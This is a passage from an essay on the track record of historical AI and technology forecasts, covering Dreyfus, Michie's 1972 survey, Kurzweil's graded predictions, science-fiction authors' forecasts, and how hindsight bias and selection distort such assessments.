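For the next few decades Dreyfus was largely right. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon, and the US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Programs with hand-written rules continued to work only in simplified settings.

In 1972, Dreyfus expanded his criticism into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that AI needed at least one of four assumptions to be true: that the brain works like a set of on/off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that people can formalise all knowledge, or that the world consists of independent facts. Few researchers still believed the first by then, and most had dropped the second by the early 1990s. But they had not given up on AI, because they had found methods that didn't need these assumptions.

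### The game he lost

Dreyfus was particularly scornful about chess. He wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and that Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old in 35 moves. As far as he could see, the only progress in nine years was that machines now played badly on a full board instead of a small one.

Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's program, and Dreyfus lost. A bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery reported the result under the headline "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was out of date within a few years. However, a program that could beat him could still be far from winning the world championship, and he was right that no computer would win it by 1967.

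It is less clear whether Dreyfus thought a computer could *never* play chess well. He denied in print having said so. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert took him to be explaining why machines could play checkers but not chess, and called the explanation a muddle.

Dreyfus was right that good chess players don't search through moves as a program does. This was a sound objection to using such programs as a theory of human thought, but it gave little reason to expect machines to play badly. Deep Blue searched far more moves than any person could, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

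### Does the favourable verdict still stand?

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 2*, called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", and found them more impressive because he had no background in AI. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, especially about ambiguity. But Dreyfus had also written that "the boundary may be near", and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought people would have to consider "non-digital automata" in the long run. Armstrong and his colleagues could already cite digital computers that won at chess and *Jeopardy!*, and produced understandable translations.

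The systems of 2025 and 2026 make these errors look more serious. Language models routinely handle sentences like the one about the councilmen, and they have met the standard Turing set in 1950. They run on digital chips, although Dreyfus had said that significant progress in such areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the only prototype was the human brain.

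Dreyfus seems to have seen what was wrong with the programs of 1965 but wrongly concluded that the computers were at fault. His defenders reasonably reply that, as Muehlhauser notes, he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that used the symbolic methods of the time. Read this way, he was right, since machines mastered language only when they learned it from data instead of following hand-written rules. But his phrase "non-digital automata" is hard to read this way.

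Papert complained that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something, he took this as a reason to think that no algorithm could. Papert was right, but his and Minsky's guess that networks with many layers would be "sterile" was wrong for much the same reason.

Another reason to be careful about praising Dreyfus is that anyone who had rejected all four of Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions would have been right about the three that can be graded, without knowing anything about computers. A reader commenting below the case study compares him to a stopped clock because he always said no. Dreyfus did better than that, because he explained which abilities were missing. But Shannon had pointed out some of the same gaps a few years earlier without concluding that digital computers had reached their limit.

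So Dreyfus still deserves the favourable verdict for what he said about symbolic AI and about the few decades after he wrote, but no longer for what he said about the limits of digital computers.

### What 67 computer scientists expected

Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were asked in 1972 how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. Michie published their answers the next year.

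| Answer | Share | Latest date it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None | Right, unless such a machine never comes |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) By the end of 1992, 27 per cent of the answers had proved wrong, and by the end of 2022, 59 per cent had. The most popular answer was therefore also the most accurate.

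The exact shares are slightly uncertain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) prints Michie's figures as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 per cent, which add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, in which case the first three together make up 29 per cent, and the last two 31 and 40 per cent.

These results don't fit the reputation of early AI researchers as wild optimists. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median answer was 50 years, while most later surveys gave medians of 30 to 40. By 2015, only about a quarter of the answers had turned out wrong. She suggests that the reputation comes from public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than what most people in a field believe. The collection of old forecasts she consulted had only eleven others from before 1980, so the survey contains several times as many opinions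 as those eleven.

But the survey can't show what the field believed in the 1950s. By 1972 these scientists had seen more than 15 years of disappointing results since the Dartmouth workshop. John McCarthy told Michie in April 1972 that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries still had to be made.

The survey was also crude. It seems to have offered only five answers, so Grace thinks some people who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If a human-level machine arrived in 2030, someone who chose 50 years and meant "about 50" would be off by only eight years. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

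Another question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The concern that Wiener, Turing and Good had raised was therefore common among specialists in 1972. Yet most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Neither opinion came with a date, so neither can yet be judged right or wrong.

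### The Evans interviews

In the mid-1970s Chris Evans, a psychologist and computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, recorded interviews with people who had built the first computers. He usually finished by asking how they had once expected computing to develop and how they thought it would progress into the 1990s. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes 13 of the interviewees and concludes that everyone who gave an opinion "got nearly everything right".

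This strong claim about the pioneers was made in print, but it concerns forecasts from the 1970s, which were mostly about hardware. Arthur Burks expected computers to become cheaper and faster, and John Atanasoff expected them to become smaller and use less electricity. Konrad Zuse thought that within a year or two a machine like his Z3, which had filled a room in 1941, would fit in a pocket. Ralph Slutz expected engineers to have small computers of their own and to dial up a large one when they needed it.

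These forecasts were good, but they weren't difficult to make. Harold Hazen said he could only extrapolate from the previous ten years, and anyone else who did that would have got most of the same answers.

The pioneers also disagreed about the cost of communications. John Pinkerton, who had worked on LEO, an early business computer, predicted that processing and storage would keep getting cheaper but that communications would not. Donald Davies, who developed packet switching, the method the internet uses to send data, thought the cost of communications could fall dramatically and expected capacity to become almost unlimited. The internet has since shown that Davies was much the better forecaster.

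Three men who had worked with Turing talked about AI, and two of them described well the route it eventually took. Allen Coombs expected the next stage of computing to be machines that find out for themselves what to learn, and Good thought the biggest potential advance was in "ultra-parallel" computers. Neither gave a date beyond the one in Evans's question.

Michie expected people to transfer knowledge from books and experts into computers, which would then assist scientists, including AI researchers. He thought this would begin a "tear away process", and that the scientific community would realise sometime between 1980 and 1985 that it had started. AI systems now assist AI researchers, about 40 years later than he expected, but people still dispute whether the process is running away.

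The article quotes hardly any answers to Evans's question about earlier expectations. The closest is from Herman Goldstine, who recalled that only a decade before, everybody had thought the future lay in terminals connected to a big computer, but now people seemed to want small machines of their own. He refused to predict what would come next because he had seen forecasters get it so wrong. John Mauchly was also reluctant, because he thought people mostly extrapolate from what they already know. F. C. Williams said that he wasn't interested in computers, and that he had stopped after making one because one out of one was a good score.

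### The grades

| Heading | Licklider | Shannon | Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Still open. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things. | Still open. A computer could imitate the brain in principle, if the brain is a machine. | Wrong. Digital computers now cope with ambiguous language. |
| Route | Partly right. He foresaw computers that work out their own way to a stated goal, but not machines that learn from whole libraries. | Partly right. He expected the work to be spread over many components, but on a new type of computer. | Partly right. Hand-written rules did fail, but digital computers were adequate. |
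| Order | Right. Partnership came long before machines that could work alone. | Right, if today's translation programs have some notion of meaning. | No claim. He sorted tasks into possible and impossible, not earlier and later. |
| Date | Partly right. Networks came on time, but speech recognition was decades late. | Partly right. He expected little from neural networks for a decade or two, but a robot in ten or fifteen years. | Right about the next few decades. |
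| Consequences | Partly right. Computers took over much clerical work in science. He thought company presidents would use them only as a hobby. | Too vague to grade. He expected computers to make many low-level decisions, but gave no date. | No claim. |

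## How hindsight chooses the prophets

Everyone who judges the pioneers' forecasts today knows that machines can hold conversations and that they learned to do so from text. This knowledge can distort a verdict in three ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Hindsight selection means choosing which people and statements to judge after seeing which forecasts came true. Graders can also reinterpret a vague statement until it fits what happened.

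Selection and reinterpretation make people look like prophets, but not all of these distortions flatter the pioneers. Someone who now thinks talking machines were inevitable will give Turing less credit for expecting them and judge Dreyfus more harshly for doubting they would come.

### One war with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, they read about 150 words on a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave the "true" ending, but each group got a different one, so three of the four endings were false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

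| Ending | Estimate by students who knew no ending | Estimate by students who had read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171 per cent, because the same facts seemed to support whichever ending a student had read. Fischhoff used four such stories, two of them about patients in therapy. Reporting an ending raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

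The students also rated how much each fact had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Selective quotation may well start in the same way, since a reader who knows that machines learned from data will find Turing's pages on the child machine important and his page on telepathy a curiosity.

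Fischhoff conceded that people might legitimately learn something about such wars from hearing how one ended. So in the second experiment, he asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. In the third, he asked them to guess what students who didn't know the ending had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. The third experiment bears directly on comparison forecasts, because a grader who asks what an informed person of 1957 would have expected is doing much the same task.

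### Remembering one's own forecasts

People also misremember what they predicted. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) asked students to estimate the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates and say which events had happened.

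For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67 per cent when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84 per cent when they were three to six months apart. The effect was much weaker for events they believed hadn't happened, where only 57 per cent tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they actually had.

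The students believed that ten per cent of the events they had originally called impossible had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30 per cent chance had happened. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff warned that people who see no surprises in the past could face many in the future. Readers who think the present state of AI was obvious in 1950 may likewise trust today's forecasts too much.

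The pioneers' late recollections therefore deserve less weight than what they wrote at the time. Simon and Minsky both later described their forecasts in ways that were easier to defend than the originals. However, Minsky remembered being less confident about something that hadn't happened, and the students' bias was weak in such cases.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, distinguishes this kind of misremembering from the belief that an event had to happen and the belief that one saw it coming. It also reports that the bias is greater when the events make a better story. The history of neural networks makes a very good story, in which a few people have an idea, others dismiss it for decades, and then it succeeds.

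### How large the bias is, and what reduces it

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to disagree about the size of the bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 and found an effect of 0.39. But the second figure is in standard deviations, and for groups of equal size the first converts to nearly the same number:

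2 × 0.17 ÷ √(1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.35

If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis that combined all the comparisons found an effect of 0.12. The bias is probably real, but it is modest and varies a lot with the task. It could make a reasonable forecaster look somewhat foolish, but it is too small to make someone who was only guessing look prophetic.

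To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend "considering the opposite", which means explaining how things might have turned out differently. In one experiment they describe, physicians who gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, but still some. Yet Guilbault and colleagues found that, on the whole, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects. Both findings can be true if this method works and many others don't. Roese and Vohs also report that knowing a subject well doesn't generally protect against the bias.

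People can also overdo the remedy. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked participants to list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out otherwise. Listing ten increased the bias, presumably because participants found it hard and concluded that there weren't many alternatives.

In *Intentionally "Biased"*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn questioned whether people are unable to ignore what they know. Most participants said they wanted to use that knowledge, and in one experiment those people accounted for the whole effect. Graders who understand why they should set the outcome aside may therefore do better than Fischhoff's students.

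We would judge the same texts by the pioneers differently if AI had developed differently. If programs with hand-written rules had learned to converse and neural networks had remained a curiosity, historians would now quote the Dartmouth proposal on thought as the manipulation of words by rules, and Rosenblatt would be remembered for a machine that the *New York Times* expected to become conscious. If progress had stopped for good in the 1990s, Dreyfus would be considered the prophet, and Turing's sentence about the year 2000 would appear in lists of famous blunders.

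### Fifty guessers

Selection can produce a prophet even if nobody has any insight. Suppose that 50 people each make ten independent claims about the future, and that every claim has a 50 per cent chance of coming true. Ten claims can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 45 give exactly eight hits, 10 give nine and 1 gives ten:

Chance that a particular person gets eight or more: (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 5.5%

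Chance that at least one of the 50 does: 1 − (1 − 0.0547)⁵⁰ ≈ 94%

On average, nearly three of the 50 will do this well. A historian who writes about only one of them can tell an impressive story in which every fact is correct.

Choosing which sentences to quote is even easier than choosing which people to quote. Someone who guesses on ten claims, with an even chance on each, gets between three and seven right 89 per cent of the time. An admirer can then quote three of the guesser's hits, and a critic can quote three misses.

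Unlike coin tosses, some forecasts are much easier to get right than others, especially those with no deadline. Lucky records are more common when the claims are easy. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being right, a particular person gets eight or more right 38 per cent of the time, and somebody among the 50 almost certainly will. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, the probability that anybody among the 50 gets eight or more right is about 0.4 per cent. A long list of specific, dated predictions that came true would therefore be strong evidence of skill, but none of the pioneers left one.

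Real forecasts aren't independent either. One person's claims often follow from a single belief, such as the belief that machines can do whatever brains do, so the claims tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, one coin toss per person settles all ten forecasts, and about half of the 50 people get all ten right. This makes perfect records more common and less impressive, since ten correct forecasts may reflect little more than one correct belief.

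Forecasters also influence one another, which lowers the chance of finding a high scorer by luck. If all 50 people made the same ten claims, they would all get the same score, and the chance of finding a high scorer would fall from 94 per cent to 5.5 per cent. But if those claims did come true, all 50 people would look like prophets. Many of the pioneers knew each other and read each other's work, so when a whole generation seems to have been right, its members may have been repeating the same forecast rather than reaching it independently.

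The figure of 50 is an assumption. Nobody knows how many people speculated about thinking machines, and the more there were, the easier it is to find someone who was right by luck. The best protection against this is to choose the forecasts by a fixed rule before checking whether they came true, as some studies try to do.

### Lovelace for both sides

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote a century before the early pioneers of computing, and people can quote her notes both for and against the claim that AI was foreseen.

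In one of her notes on the Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace suggested that it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could use. Researchers met that condition in the 1950s and used the ILLIAC computer to compose music, so her claim about what was possible proved right more than a hundred years later.

In another note she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and that it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing treated this as an objection to thinking machines, and answered that machines often took him by surprise. If Lovelace meant all possible computers, she was wrong, because nobody knows how to write out the orders for the conversations a language model can hold. If she meant only Babbage's engine, she was sensibly describing a machine that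 nobody had thought of teaching, not making a forecast.

The two notes are consistent, since a machine could compose music by following people's rules without originating anything in her sense. But a writer can make her a prophet of creative machines by quoting only the music, or the first sceptic by quoting only the denial. She introduced the denial by warning that people tend to overrate a new subject at first and then, in reaction, to undervalue it. A writer could easily present that warning, too, as a forecast of AI's later decades of enthusiasm and disappointment.

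### A remark that von Neumann may have made

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, died in 1957. A year later his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. People later used "the singularity" to mean runaway progress by intelligent machines.

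Ulam's sentence is about technology in general. It doesn't mention machines or intelligence, give a date, or explain how the change would come about. Yet Lewis writes in an admiring essay, *The Architect of Tomorrow*, that von Neumann "was essentially describing the potential for an intelligence explosion".

One way to test such a reading is to ask what other futures the sentence would have fitted. If a nuclear war had destroyed most of the world's cities in 1962, or if biologists had redesigned the human body, von Neumann would seem just as prophetic. He therefore deserves very little credit for the fact that his remark also fits AI. He did compare computers with brains in his lectures, so he and Ulam may well have discussed intelligent machines, but this sentence is no evidence that they did. Its claim about consequences is too vague to grade, and it shouldn't count as a forecast of AI.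 Ulam may have misremembered the conversation, though later events in AI can't have influenced his 1958 account.

Lewis also says that von Neumann "envisioned every possible future" connected with computing, climate, energy and war. Yet according to the same essay, he thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and argued for striking first. This forecast was clearer than the one about the singularity, but it was wrong, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without such a war.

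### Right for a good reason

The best reply on the pioneers' behalf is that they weren't guessing. They had an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has the right program and enough time and storage. Turing had proved a version of this in 1936.
2. The brain is a physical system, and calculation can imitate the behaviour of physical systems as closely as necessary.
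3. So there is some program that would make a computer behave as a brain does.

Few people outside the field accepted the conclusion in 1950, and distinguished scientists such as Jefferson argued against it. Someone who reaches an unpopular conclusion by steps that others can check, and turns out to be right, has shown skill rather than luck. The argument also offers some protection against hindsight, because anyone can examine its steps without looking at what happened later, and their soundness hasn't changed since 1950.

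This is a good defence of the claim that thinking machines were possible, but its second step was an assumption that many people doubted. The critics had arguments too, so a defender has to show that the pioneers' argument was better, and knowing the outcome makes that harder to judge fairly. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than students who didn't. Today's language models also don't test the second step directly, because nobody built them by imitating a brain in detail. They show that a machine can converse, as Turing expected, but they would show this even if some things that brains do were impossible to calculate.

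The defence doesn't extend to dates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that imitating one second of a brain's activity takes 10¹⁶ operations:

At 100,000 operations a second: 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years

At 10¹⁸ operations a second: 0.01 seconds

The argument is equally sound for both machines, so it gives no reason to expect success in ten years rather than ten thousand. The pioneers had to base their dates on something else. Turing used his estimate of the storage required, and Simon and Newell used a handful of new programs.

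The argument implies that a suitable program exists, but provides no method for finding it, except possibly copying the brain. Minsky and Rosenblatt could both accept the argument and still put their hopes in rival methods. It also doesn't imply that different kinds of machines will arrive in any particular order, so Wiener could expect automatic factories before machines that handle language.

Some of the pioneers gave good arguments for their other claims. Turing gave one for teaching machines instead of programming them by hand, and Wiener gave one for his warning about machines with the wrong purpose. A reader in 1960 could have checked both arguments, and each deserves separate credit. No pioneer gave an argument nearly as good for the date when artificial intelligence would arrive.

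## What happens when old forecasts are scored in bulk

A fair test of old forecasts starts with choosing texts by a rule that doesn't depend on who turned out to be right, so that graders can't pick out the successful forecasters afterwards. Researchers then extract every forecast from those texts, so that the failures count as well as the successes. Several graders judge the forecasts without seeing one another's grades, which shows how much a score depends on who gave it.

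A forecaster's score can depend a great deal on who does the grading. Graders have put the accuracy of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions at anywhere from 7 to 94 per cent.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Two researchers had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machine intelligence.

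Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, and a group's answers with their median. If someone had given a date only for a machine somewhat below human level, or far above it, he used that date unchanged.

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. Such a date is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too distant to check for most of a career. Of 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34 per cent) gave a date for AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence for the pattern, and nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. They found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

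I. J. Good fits the joke better than most, because his predicted date for the machine moved later as time passed and stayed about equally far away. In 1959, 1962 and 1970, he predicted it would arrive in 20, 16 and 24 years, respectively. In 1965 he said "within the twentieth century", and the midpoint of the remaining 35 years was 17 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that experts might do badly here because they get no feedback on when human-level AI will arrive. People become good at judgments when they make them repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", where success takes a known kind of work, from "insight", where somebody has to have a new idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians, they note, seldom try to say when somebody will solve a major problem such as the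 Riemann hypothesis. Turing was estimating grind when he gave his figure of sixty programmers for fifty years, but the job also needed new ideas.

### The experts who weren't

The best-known result of the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. The public data have no column identifying experts. They do have a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, and exactly 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority" in it.

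The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and outsiders who relied on experts. An expert who offered a model or an argument therefore went into the other group. Kurzweil, Good and three others appear in both groups, so the paper was partly comparing people with themselves.

Armstrong then supplied new figures for four kinds of forecaster, including AGI researchers. These researchers work directly towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

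| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The table can't show which group is right. It also doesn't show that expertise makes people optimistic, because people who already expect AI soon may be more likely to choose AGI research as a career.

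The paper also reported that 15 failed forecasts had much the same spread as the rest, and cited this as a reason to distrust recent forecasts. But a forecast can fail only once its date has passed, so the failed group leaves out most long-range forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that comparing failures with the whole collection isn't the same as comparing old forecasts with new ones.

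### Cleaning the collection

In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, Grace's group cut the number of forecasts from 95 to 65. They removed duplicates, survey averages, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some entries that weren't about general AI, and added a few forecasts that the searchers had missed.

AI Impacts also read the dates differently. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "within about 100 years", but a midpoint rule can put the two forecasts 50 years apart. Applied strictly, the rule would turn Simon's "within twenty years" of 1960 into a forecast for 1970, though he never gave that date. AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which each person's words implied that AI was more likely than not. The median moved from 2030 to 2037.

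Only six of the forecasts were from before 1980, and all six expected AI sooner than the 30 years that was typical of the collection. If each had an even chance of falling on either side of that figure, the probability of this would be:

(½)⁶ = 1 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6%

This is weaker evidence that the pioneers were unusually optimistic than it looks, because the calculation treats the six as independent, although the early researchers read and influenced one another. The six also chose to publish a date, and AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The 1972 survey was more pessimistic than these six statements.

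Muehlhauser objected to the collection of forecasts itself. By his count, the earliest AI scientists made only 5 of the 65 forecasts, a close-knit group of futurists made 18, and 23 came from one series of interviews. Most of the interviews had appeared on a website that MIRI created, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, which paid for the search. The searchers seem to have found the people they had the closest ties to. A search that started among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different forecasts. We would learn very little about the pioneers from even a perfect analysis of these 65.

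### One futurist, many graders

In a 1999 book, Kurzweil, an inventor who later became a director of engineering at Google, described life in 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers graded 172 of his predictions for 2009 as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Luu later graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia.

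| Grader | Predictions | True or roughly true |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, another count | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10, chosen at random | 50% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | 7% |

The lists differ, so not all of the variation is due to the graders. But the two groups of volunteers worked from the same list, and their scores still differed by 12 points. Kurzweil's 86 per cent includes 12 predictions that he considered essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two. Without those, his score is 78 per cent.

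Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several other reasons for the gap. Kurzweil may think new technologies are more widespread than they are, while graders may not have heard of the latest ones. He may also divide his text into predictions differently than the graders do. One passage said that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads were still mostly conventional. A grader marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage is a miss if counted as one prediction but scores 50 per cent if the halves are counted separately, even though anyone could have written the second half by assuming that nothing would change.

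Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were often quite specific. That seems fair, but nobody has calculated the success rate expected by chance, which could range from near zero for random statements about the future to near 100 per cent for unsurprising ones.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of them. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 24 per cent of the grades were true or weakly true, and 52 per cent were plain false. Some people think Kurzweil was right but ten years early, while others think he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Grading the same list again in 2029 and 2039 could test both explanations.

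This time the organisers also measured how much the graders disagreed. If true counts as 1 and false as 5, the standard deviation of the grades is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half say true and half say false. The average standard deviation was 0.97, so a typical grade was about one step from the middle of the group. The graders agreed completely on only five predictions, marking all five false. Using 34 graders cancels out most individual quirks, but not a prejudice they all share.

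*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* required graders to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They were to mark a prediction for 2018 false or weakly false if it came true a year or so later, but one for "around 2018" could still count as true. Graders also had to ignore the pandemic. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, which was false in 2019 but became true a few months later for reasons unrelated to his argument.

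### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who hadn't become famous for being right. He remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, looked up who they were, and had Arb Research, a small consultancy, grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their essays, nonfiction books and interviews, because the three were famous for their fiction and not for these predictions.

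Karnofsky reported the results in June 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Over about eight weeks, Arb had searched 475 files, roughly a third of the authors' non-fiction, and paid contractors to help grade hundreds of forecasts. Arb also offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of a mistake they found. The table covers forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding the 69 that Arb found ambiguous. The last column is the total minus the forecasts about technology alone.

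| Author | All correct | Technology alone | Its effects on the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three were better at predicting what technology would do than what would follow from it. *Futurism's Track Record* reports a similar impression from reading many old forecasts, that futurists judge feasibility much better than dates or social consequences. Wiener's record looks similar too, since he was right that learning machines would surprise their makers but wrong about mass unemployment.

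Arb rated each forecast's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). On forecasts rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Heinlein also wrote in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two forecasts was bound to come true.

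The difficulty ratings are useful but uncertain, because the graders had to guess what people believed at the time while knowing what happened later. In 1964 Clarke wrote that satellites would let us contact friends anywhere on Earth even if we didn't know where they were, and that people might do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London. Arb first rated this forecast as difficult, then lowered the rating to 3, but Karnofsky thought the higher rating was correct.

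The percentages also depend on the ambiguous cases. Fourteen of Asimov's 66 forecasts were ambiguous or near misses:

All 14 count as wrong: 23 ÷ 66 ≈ 35%

All 14 left out: 23 ÷ 52 ≈ 44%

All 14 count as right: 37 ÷ 66 ≈ 56%

Most of the forecasts had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. This method would not work for Turing, who allowed about 50 years for two forecasts, 100 for another and a thousand for machines taking control. The average is about 300 years, so his undated forecasts could not be marked wrong until the 23rd century.

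Heinlein looks far better when a grader starts from the present and looks for resemblances in his work. His 1966 novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* comes fourth in Yu's ranking of science fiction, with 61 points, four behind the winner. Yu was struck by a scene in which a computer learns what is funny from jokes that two people have graded for it, which resembles the way developers now train language models on human judgments. But this is one scene from a novel, and Heinlein got about two-thirds of his settled forecasts wrong.

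### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine", or at worst mediocre. He had a stake in the answer, since he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and people kept replying that nobody can predict so far ahead. He thought forecasts about AI would deserve attention even if they were no better than Asimov's.

A few months later Luu published a much harsher assessment. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10 per cent of the time, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu couldn't score several others because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead.

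The results differ partly because Arb graded novelists who speculated on the side, while Luu graded people known for their visions of the future. Luu thought most of them had only a cocktail-party understanding of their subjects and applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. For contrast, he added some better forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, but he chose them from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison.

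The grading rule matters at least as much. Luu graded forecasts as written. By that standard, Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on a list from 2004. If a forecast gets credit for pointing in the right direction, which is how Luu says people often grade futurists, the same list scores 7 or 8:

As written: 4.5 ÷ 9 = 50%

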